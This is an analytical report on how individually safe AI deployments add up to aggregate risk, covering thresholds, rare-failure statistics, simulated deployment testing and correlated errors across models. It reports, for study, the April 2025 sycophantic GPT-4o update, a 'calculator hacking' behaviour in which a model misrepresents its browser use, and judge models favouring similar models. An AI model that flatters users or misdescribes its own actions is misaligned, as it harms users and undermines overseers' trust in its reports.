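# Aggregate risk from individually safe AI deployments: thresholds and how to evaluate them

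## How safe uses can add up to a dangerous whole

Aggregate risk from AI is the harm, and the chance of very large harm, that all the uses of one or more AI systems produce together. It can be high even when each use is safe on its own. Developers test their models before release, and a few legal regimes have begun to require this, but the tests mostly concern how one model handles one request or task, not whether millions of people or thousands of firms can safely rely on it at the same time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes the same distinction for finance. The firm running an AI agent is responsible for managing that agent's risk, while a large population of agents can threaten the stability of the financial system.

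### Models, deployments and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models learned to do this from very large amounts of data. People rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful content. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

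An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little or no human help, planning its steps and using tools such as a web browser or a payment service. A chatbot can tell a customer which savings account pays more, while an agent can also open the account and move the money. Such actions matter for aggregate risk because payments, orders and software changes alter the conditions that other people and agents face.

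Deployment means putting a system into operational use. The word also refers to the result, so a hospital's booking agent and an airline's complaints agent are separate deployments even if both run on the same model. A popular model can have a great many deployments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that neither developers nor regulators can easily track them all.

Deployment scale is how widely people use a system. One can measure it by users, uses, decisions, running agents or market share, and the right measure depends on the harm. For wrong medical answers it is probably the number of answers, and for a run on a bank it is the share of that bank's deposits.

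### What testers learn before a release

The most common test is a large set of prompts with a way to grade the replies. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Mythos 5.1, testers sent it harmful requests, both as single messages and over longer conversations, as well as harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The model rarely refused the harmless requests. It gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did, and in the longer conversations it performed about as well as its predecessor.

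Results like these usually come as a rate. In one set of tests, OpenAI used jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, to seek forbidden help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but the number of attempts that succeed in the world also depends on how many people try, which no set of prompts can measure. The 8.5% failure rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the test requests are hard on purpose. OpenAI also tests on difficult requests taken from real use, which makes the sample more realistic, but each grade still covers only one reply to one request.

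Testers use dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone do grave harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Some compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The results show what one model can do, or can help one person do. A single determined user may be enough to cause the worst of these harms, so the tests take little account of how many people use the model.

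In red-teaming, people or automated attackers search for ways to make a system fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates the method as effective at finding weaknesses, but notes that red teams sometimes miss them and that the work is particularly difficult when several agents interact. A failure found by a red team is solid evidence, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, as developers acknowledge about their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

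Better tests of the same kind would fix only some of this. Testing a million prompts instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in one use. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls current safety methods such as training and output filters "pointwise" because they govern how one copy of a model responds to one input. Most tests are pointwise too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that failures between agents often need time to emerge and grow, so a question-and-answer test will generally miss them, even if every agent passes it.

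There is still a reasonable case for concentrating on the model, because a developer who fixes a fault there removes it from every product built on that model. This takes far less work than asking each customer to guard against the fault. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute presents this case but mostly supports its critics, arguing that harm comes from the way technical parts, people and institutions act together. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, where the broken levee drew most of the attention and led to $14.5 billion of new flood defences, although weak public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

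However, a harm that depends on context does not necessarily depend on scale. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that met technical standards but ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. That harm is present in a single use, and a better test of the tool could have caught it. The hard cases are those in which a tester could examine any single use in its real setting, however closely, and find nothing wrong.

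### Per-use risk and aggregate risk

Per-use risk is the probability and severity of harm from one use of an AI system, taken alone. Aggregate risk covers all uses of one or more systems together.

If each use causes an expected harm h and there are N uses, the expected total harm is N × h. This holds even when the uses depend on one another, as long as h stays the same as N grows. But h often changes, because a use that is harmless when few others are doing the same thing may be harmful when many are. The expected total is also a poor guide to the worst day, since the same yearly total can be spread evenly or come from one disaster.

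Some developers instead assess marginal risk, which is how much a new model adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. This can also hide a growing total. For models that anyone can download, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial increase, even if each looked acceptable at the time.

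### An invented example: the finance agent

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a personal finance agent that watches the news and moves its user's cash elsewhere when the user's bank looks weak. This makes sense for each user, because a transfer costs almost nothing and a user whose money is stuck in a failing bank can lose a great deal. A tester gives the agent a mix of alarming and harmless headlines and finds that it moves the money when it should and otherwise leaves it alone.

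One bank has £10 billion of deposits and £1.5 billion of cash. The rest of the money is out on loan and the bank cannot get it back in a day. Let f be the fraction of the bank's deposits that the agent manages. When a bad headline appears, every copy of the agent reacts to the same signal, and together they move 60% of the money they manage. Withdrawals are then

0.6 × f × £10 billion = f × £6 billion,

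which exceeds the bank's £1.5 billion of cash when f is greater than 1.5 ÷ 6, or 25%.

| Share of deposits the agent manages | Withdrawals | Position of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.6 billion | £0.9 billion of cash left |
| 20% | £1.2 billion | £0.3 billion of cash left |
| 25% | £1.5 billion | no cash left |
| 30% | £1.8 billion | £0.3 billion short |

The model and its answers to any test prompt are the same at 20% and at 30%. If anything, the advice looks better at 30%, because the bank will run out of cash and customers who stay will be left waiting. This could happen even if the bad headline were false, since a sound bank with the same cash would also run short.

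More generally, the threshold is the bank's cash divided by its deposits and by the proportion of managed money that the agent moves. With £2 billion of cash it would be about 33%. If the agent moved 90% of the money instead of 60%, it would fall to about 17%, and if the agent moved only 10%, no share of the market would be enough to exhaust the cash. So the threshold depends on the bank as much as on the agent, and someone who examines only the model has no reason to look up how much cash a bank holds. (The sum also leaves out second-round effects, such as other depositors who see the withdrawals and join in.)

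### Two kinds of threshold

Where harm simply adds up, it rises in proportion to deployment scale, with no sudden change at any point. A regulator, an insurer or the developer may still decide that harm above some limit is unacceptable. The scale at which harm reaches that limit is a tolerance threshold. If the limit is L and the expected harm per use is h, the threshold is L ÷ h uses, so halving h doubles the permissible scale, and halving L halves it.

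A tipping threshold is the scale at which the behaviour of the whole changes in kind. The graph may stay flat over a wide range and then bend sharply upwards or jump. In the finance example, the bank pays everything it owes at any share up to 25%. Above that, the unpaid sum grows by £60 million with each percentage point, and the bank stops functioning as a bank because it cannot pay its depositors. The 25% threshold results from the cash, the deposits and the agent's behaviour, rather than from anyone choosing it.

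Nagaraj and Lee derive another threshold, for a compromise that spreads from agent to agent. The outbreak stays small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, but above one it can take over a sizeable fraction of all the agents, however many there are. Their proof assumes an idealised random network with very many agents, and they offer the result as a guide to design rather than a guarantee about any real fleet.

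The same deployment can have both thresholds. A supervisor might decide that no single signal should be able to trigger withdrawals of more than £600 million from the invented bank, which sets a tolerance threshold at 10% of deposits. The bank could still pay at 11%, because the tipping threshold is 25%, but the lower limit gives the supervisor a margin of safety.

The practical difference is how much warning an evaluator gets. Near a tolerance threshold, the evaluator can count harms as they occur and see the total approach the limit, and a small overshoot means slightly more harm than someone was willing to accept. Near a tipping threshold, there may be no harms to count. The bank with 20% of its deposits under the agent has paid every customer in full, so a count of failed payments would be zero and could falsely reassure the evaluator. The evaluator has to measure the distance to the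 threshold instead, which here means knowing the agent's share of deposits and the bank's cash.

For most of society, nobody has numbers as clear as these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that when many people rely on AI, small losses of individual autonomy could add up and cross thresholds with broader effects. It calls this highly speculative and says there is a lack of methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects.

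### Aggregate risk and "systemic risk"

Many writers would call all of this systemic risk, a term that causes much confusion. In finance it usually means the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than one of its members. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that result from widespread deployment across society. The European Union's AI Act ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticise this choice in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* because less advanced models can also cause widespread disruption.

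The EU usage has shaped what evaluators measure. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) rates 18 models in the four systemic-risk categories of the EU's code of practice for AI developers: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Scores fall by 14 to 37 points when the worst case replaces the average. But the averages are of a model's test results, so they give little evidence about what happens when many people use it.

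Aggregate risk overlaps with systemic risk as the EU defines it, but the two are different. One person using a model to help make a biological weapon is a systemic risk but not an aggregate one, because the danger comes from a single use. A mediocre model that gives slightly bad advice to a hundred million people carries aggregate risk, though it may fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk. Aggregate risk includes both kinds of harm that Hacker and colleagues distinguish: harms that simply add up, and collective harms, which exceed the sum of what individuals suffer because an institution has stopped functioning.

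### Four mechanisms

Safe uses can add up to serious harm in four main ways:

- Accumulation: a harm that is rare or slight in each use becomes large in total because people use the system so often.
- Shared failure: many deployments depend on the same model, or on very similar ones, and one fault makes them all fail at the same time.
- Interaction: systems react to one another or to the same signal, and together they produce a result that none would have produced alone, including overload, where they demand more of an institution than it can supply.
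- Spread: one faulty or compromised system causes others connected to it to fail, and those affect others in turn.

The finance agent is an example of interaction, specifically overload, and nothing in it malfunctioned. Accumulation normally leads to a tolerance threshold, while interaction and spread can be expected to produce tipping thresholds. Shared failure is harder to match to either type, because adding deployments makes the eventual failure bigger but not necessarily more likely.

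## Rare failures multiplied by very many uses

Accumulation is the simplest of the four mechanisms. No use affects any other, the chance of failure per use stays the same, and total harm grows in proportion to the number of uses. The hard part is estimating that chance, because a failure that matters at a billion uses a day may be far too rare to show up in an ordinary test.

### From a rate to a count

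Let p be the probability that one use fails and N the number of uses. The expected number of failures is pN. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

because each use goes well with probability 1 − p, and all N of them must go well for there to be no failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. That makes one harmful reply a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, since some days have two or three and others none.

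The expected number of failures is a useful measure for minor errors, such as wrong answers about train times, but for a catastrophe, where one case is already too many, the useful measure is the chance of at least one. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% chance of some disaster, and each use has a probability p of one in a trillion of causing it. The tolerance threshold is then about 0.01 ÷ p, or ten billion uses, which a system with a billion uses a day reaches in ten days.

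The formula for the probability of at least one failure holds only if failures are independent, and they are not when many deployments share a faulty model. Calculating the expected number of failures does not require independence.

### What a clean test rules out

A tester who runs n trials and sees no failures has not shown that p is zero. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, one sets the chance of a clean run to 5%:

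(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, p could still be as high as 0.0003, which would produce 300,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day.

| Chance of failure per use | Expected failures a day at a billion uses | Chance of at least one that day | Clean tests needed to rule out a higher rate |
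|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | practically certain | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | practically certain | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% | 3 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 3 trillion |

The 300,000 figure is an upper bound, and the true number may be far lower. The bound holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of real use and the grader recognises failures. If the prompts leave out some kind of request, a test with no failures provides no evidence about that kind.

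Language models also normally pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply today may get a harmful one tomorrow. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely reply, but over 10,000 random tries per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Rewording a request could also change the risk. For one request to the model Phi-4, an innocent paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The requests were deliberately harmful, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, but they show that a tester learns little from trying one wording once.

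Some methods need fewer samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful replies from the altered version, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the brute-force checks used 10,000 samples per request, which is too few to confirm an estimate like five in a trillion. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards half-finished replies that seem to be heading for a failure.

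### Forecasting the worst prompts from a small test

Another approach is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, set out to predict the worst of tens of thousands of prompts from a test of 100 to 1,000. Their starting point is that a prompt which didn't fail in the test may still have come closer to failing than others did. They measure this with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour on any one try. The method has five steps:

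1. Draw test prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts than the test contained.
5. Convert the scores on the line back into probabilities.

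The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight on this plot. They support this choice with an analogy to how models improve during training, but do not prove it.

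In an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, the tenth worst has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6) and the worst has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^−4). The size of the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, as prompts became ten times rarer. On the line, every further factor of ten shrinks it by a third of what remains. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

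To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with results from larger ones. Forecasts for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have missed by far more than the average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also forecast what they call "aggregate risk", the chance of at least one bad reply when each prompt gets a single answer. This report uses the term more broadly. They extrapolated from 1,000 test prompts to as many as 500,000, with an average error of a factor of about 20.

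Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step. The average error for the worst prompt fell to a factor of about 1.5, which is encouraging because whole replies are closer to what a developer cares about.

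The range is a bigger worry, because the extrapolation never covered more than three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses covers six. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but checking it would take an enormous number of prompts. They also assumed that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts, but real attackers adapt their prompts.

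Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. It underestimated the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. The forecast can be accurate only if the tail stays straight out to deployment scale and the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out worst. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a peculiar kind that breaks the model, a million test prompts will probably include none, and the line will describe only the other prompts. Ten billion deployment prompts would include about a hundred of that kind. The forecasts did better in the 2025 experiments, perhaps because language models wrote those prompts to order, which probably made them more alike than real users' prompts.

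Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast, training it so that its worst scores fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with traps, and worst-case risk also fell. It is too early to say whether this would work on a commercial model.

### Replaying real conversations

The obvious way to avoid unrepresentative prompts is to use real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI now does this before some releases. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the released model,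 which OpenAI can later check against real traffic.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of some forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Replayed conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. A detector model classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, about the same as for real traffic, compared with nearly all of the traditional test material.

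For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that no rate would change, mainly because many rates hardly moved. Its largest error was a 21-fold underestimate. It predicted that 1.7 replies in 100,000 would involve "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the actual figure was 35.2. At a billion replies a day, that is the difference between 17,000 and 352,000 such replies. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect to be able to fix.

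The other limit is that OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and more data won't easily fix this. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate would still happen nearly 5,000 times a day. Replaying traffic therefore works well for common and moderately rare failures, but for very rare ones evaluators still need deliberate attacks or extrapolation, which is uncertain.

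Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so testers have another model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues made such simulations of coding work realistic enough that a model asked to pick out the real one was right only about half the time. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a similar simulation for customer-service agents caught failed tool calls before they reached customers, but did not test side effects or how the company's own systems would behave.

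### Small shares of a very large population

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this amounts to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. With a billion weekly users, the same percentages would give 700,000 people in the first group and 1.5 million in each of the others.

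These are counts of people in possible distress, not of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and some may have got useful help. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. A detector that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of healthy users would produce more false alarms than there are users in the psychosis and mania group.

Estimating harm from the number of people in distress also requires the chance that a reply makes matters worse. If that happened to a hypothetical 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, it would affect 12,000 people a week. OpenAI estimates that an update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80% in these areas, but it did not publish the remaining rate. Grading single replies may also miss part of the problem. In later work, OpenAI describes signals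 of risk that are spread across many messages and become clear only over time.

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, explained in 1985 why small risks deserve attention in a large population. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* he argued that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. Suppose that a chatbot seriously harms one in 1,000 of a million vulnerable users, and one in 100,000 of 500 million others. That is 1,000 cases among the vulnerable and 5,000 among everyone else, so perfect protection for the vulnerable would still leave five-sixths of the harm. (If the risk to the others were one in a million, they would account for only 500 cases, and the priority would be reversed.)

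Rose's argument favours measures that lower everyone's risk a little, but he also pointed out that they offer hardly anything to each person who has to put up with them. OpenAI has tried both targeted and broad measures. It sends sensitive conversations to safer models, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which most people who see them probably don't need.

### A fault that passed the tests

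The clearest case of a slight fault reaching a huge population is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had gone through OpenAI's normal checks, which *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Results on the standard sets of test prompts generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the old version, which took about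 another day.

A larger test of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the rule of three applies only to failures that the grader counts, and nobody was counting these. The user trial may even have been misleading, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the problem. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

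Two days of use by the whole population revealed the fault. A slower, staged release might have revealed it with fewer people exposed, if someone had been looking for it.

### When a large count is an improvement

A serious objection to counting failures is that any system used a billion times a day will fail many times, and so did whatever people used before. If the new system fails less often than the old one, it can be a large improvement despite its many failures, and restricting it would lead to more deaths or greater financial losses.

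Driverless taxis are the best test of this because they replace human driving, which has good records. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82% fewer. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower.

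Waymo's cars have been in 182 injury crashes, and the count rises as the fleet grows. Waymo argues that the rate matters, not the count, and it is right for miles that a human would otherwise have driven. The argument is weaker if cheap taxis lead people to travel more, since an extra trip adds risk without replacing any. But on these figures, total injury crashes would exceed the old level only if Waymo's cars drove more than 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced (3.77 ÷ 0.67).

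Waymo made this comparison itself. The figure for human drivers excludes freeways, and Waymo raised it to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of this looks large enough to explain an 82% gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached the same general conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which used data from about 50 million driverless miles. But very rare crashes are harder to rule out, because by the rule of three, a type of crash that had never happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles.

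So the objection succeeds for Waymo, on injuries and on the roads where its cars drive, because the injury rate for the human drivers it replaces is known. Chatbots mostly lack a known rate to compare against. A person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts might otherwise have called a helpline, talked to a friend or told no one, and OpenAI's estimates don't include a comparison with any of these. The sycophantic GPT-4o could be compared with the version before it, and it was worse.

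A lower failure rate does not guarantee fewer failures when most of the uses are new. If a model is half as likely as its predecessor to give dangerous help in any one use, but people use it ten times as much, it will give dangerous help five times as often.

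## Many deployments that share one model

Running a system in many places makes its failures more predictable, provided the failures are independent. Suppose 1,000 clinics each use an AI assistant to decide which patients see a doctor first, and each assistant fails on 1% of days. If the causes are local, such as a broken connection, about ten assistants fail on a typical day and hardly ever more than 25, so neighbouring clinics can help out. But if the only cause is a fault in a model that all the clinics share, all 1,000 assistants fail on the same day, on average once every 100 days.

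The average is ten failures a day in both cases, and a tester who watched a single clinic would see the same 1% failure rate. The cases differ in whether there is a common shock, a single event that makes many deployments fail at once. It could be a faulty model update, an outage at the developer or a newly discovered way to trick the model. A population of deployments that depend on the same model, or on very similar ones, is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where a single pest can ruin a region that has planted only one variety.

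Expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst few per cent of outcomes, shows the difference. In the table, it is the average share of clinics without an assistant on the worst 5% of days.

| Number of clinics | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 20% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 20% |

As more clinics join, a bad day becomes more like an average day if their faults are independent. If they share a fault, the worst five days in every 100 consist of one day when every clinic fails and four when none does, however many clinics there are. The first column can also be read as the number of models, so if ten equally popular models with unrelated faults served the clinics, the figure would be 11%.

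### The part of the risk that does not average out

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this in a preliminary monograph from August 2026. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the monograph gives only their own views. It takes the rules banks use to manage the risk of relying on a faulty model and extends them to a fleet of AI agents built on one model.

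In their theorem on common shocks (Theorem 2.4), the harm from agent k over some period is

L_k = a_k × J + ξ_k.

J is the common shock, which equals M with probability p_sys and zero otherwise. The loading a_k is how hard the shock hits agent k, and ξ_k is the harm from causes peculiar to that agent, with an average of μ. The number τ sets the tail, so τ = 0.95 means the worst 5% of periods. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the harm per agent approaches

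M × p_sys ÷ (1 − τ) + μ.

The proof has two main steps. First, in a very large fleet the individual terms average out to μ, so the harm per agent is M + μ in periods with a shock and μ in periods without one. Second, the worst 5% of periods include every period with a shock, and shock periods make up a fraction p_sys ÷ (1 − τ) of that 5%.

With M = 1, p_sys = 0.01 and τ = 0.95, the shared part of the tail is 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.20 per agent at any fleet size. The shock adds only M × p_sys = 0.01 per agent to the ordinary average, so looking only at averages would understate its effect on bad periods by a factor of 20. The total shared harm in the tail grows with the fleet, from 200 units for 1,000 agents to 2,000 units for 10,000.

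The theorem assumes that the shock either strikes in full or not at all, that the individual harms are independent of it and of one another, and that the loadings average one. The shock must also be no more common than the tail (p_sys ≤ 1 − τ). Agents do not react to one another in this version, and Nagaraj and Lee show separately that such reactions can raise the floor. They chose their parameters for illustration and leave estimating real ones as an open problem. The theorem therefore shows that a common shock puts a floor under the risk, but not how high that floor is for any real model.

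Expected shortfall can also make a very rare shock look harmless. If the shock in the example had a probability of one in 10,000, the shared part would be only 0.002, even though the shock would still make every agent fail. An evaluator should therefore also report the loss if the shock occurs.

Developers can lower the floor by exposing fewer agents to the model. If only half of the agents use it, the average loading halves and the shared part falls to 0.10. A developer who first sends an update to 5% of agents keeps the shared part at 0.01 during the trial, which is why Nagaraj and Lee recommend staged updates.

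The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a common shock, so adding more users would not have diluted the fault. If ten unrelated models had each served a tenth of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, a fault in one would have reached about 50 million people. The benefit of using separate models would have been smaller if the other developers had also rewarded their models for thumbs-up ratings and made the same mistake.

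### How many independent deployments a fleet is worth

Most real fleets fall between the two columns of the table. Two clinics with the same model may give it different instructions and see different patients, so they will sometimes fail together and sometimes apart. The correlation ρ measures this on a scale where 0 means that their failures are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. If every pair among n deployments has correlation ρ, the fleet is worth

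n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent deployments. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish and rests on how much an average varies. Averaging n independent quantities divides the variance by n. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each deployment now tends to move with the n − 1 others.

At a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 10 whether there are 1,000 deployments or a million, because it cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a small test, gives 1,000 deployments an effective number of only 91.

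The effective number measures ordinary variation, and estimates of the chance of a disaster that rely on it can be badly wrong. Suppose that each clinic's assistant still fails on 1% of days, and that one failure in ten comes from a fault that stops all the assistants at once. The correlation is then about 0.1, so the 1,000 assistants are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The chance that ten independent assistants would all fail on the same day is one in 10^20, but all 1,000 of these assistants fail together on about one day in every 1,000.

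### Different models, similar mistakes

Organisations can reduce this risk by choosing different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. Hacker and colleagues therefore distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the synchronised failure of several models with similar training data or designs.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for such similarity in the answers on two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. To exclude agreement on correct answers, they took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the one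 with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Part of the overlap beyond random choice probably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But this doesn't explain why some pairs overlap so much more than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, picked the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

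Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just because both are right. The measure, which they call CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A value of zero means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. For the two models above, chance agreement on questions with four options is about 81.3%, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a value of 0.46. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, instead of only its top choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate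 models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

Similar mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. When nine models graded free-text answers, each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after a correction for accuracy. A model may therefore overlook faults it shares with the model it is checking.

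Both papers rely on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now about two years old or more. Their measures also differ from the correlation in Kish's formula, which depends on how often two models fail on the same question, whether or not they give the same wrong answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation. Nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence relates to another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual vote reached 72.0%, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were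 independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and counted a model as wrong if it differed from the human majority, so some of the models' answers on those 51 items may have been reasonable. But on three other sets of items, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports much the same for legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

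Picking models from different families may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break joint failure down into accuracy and correlation. If two models each have an error rate p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail on the same item is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

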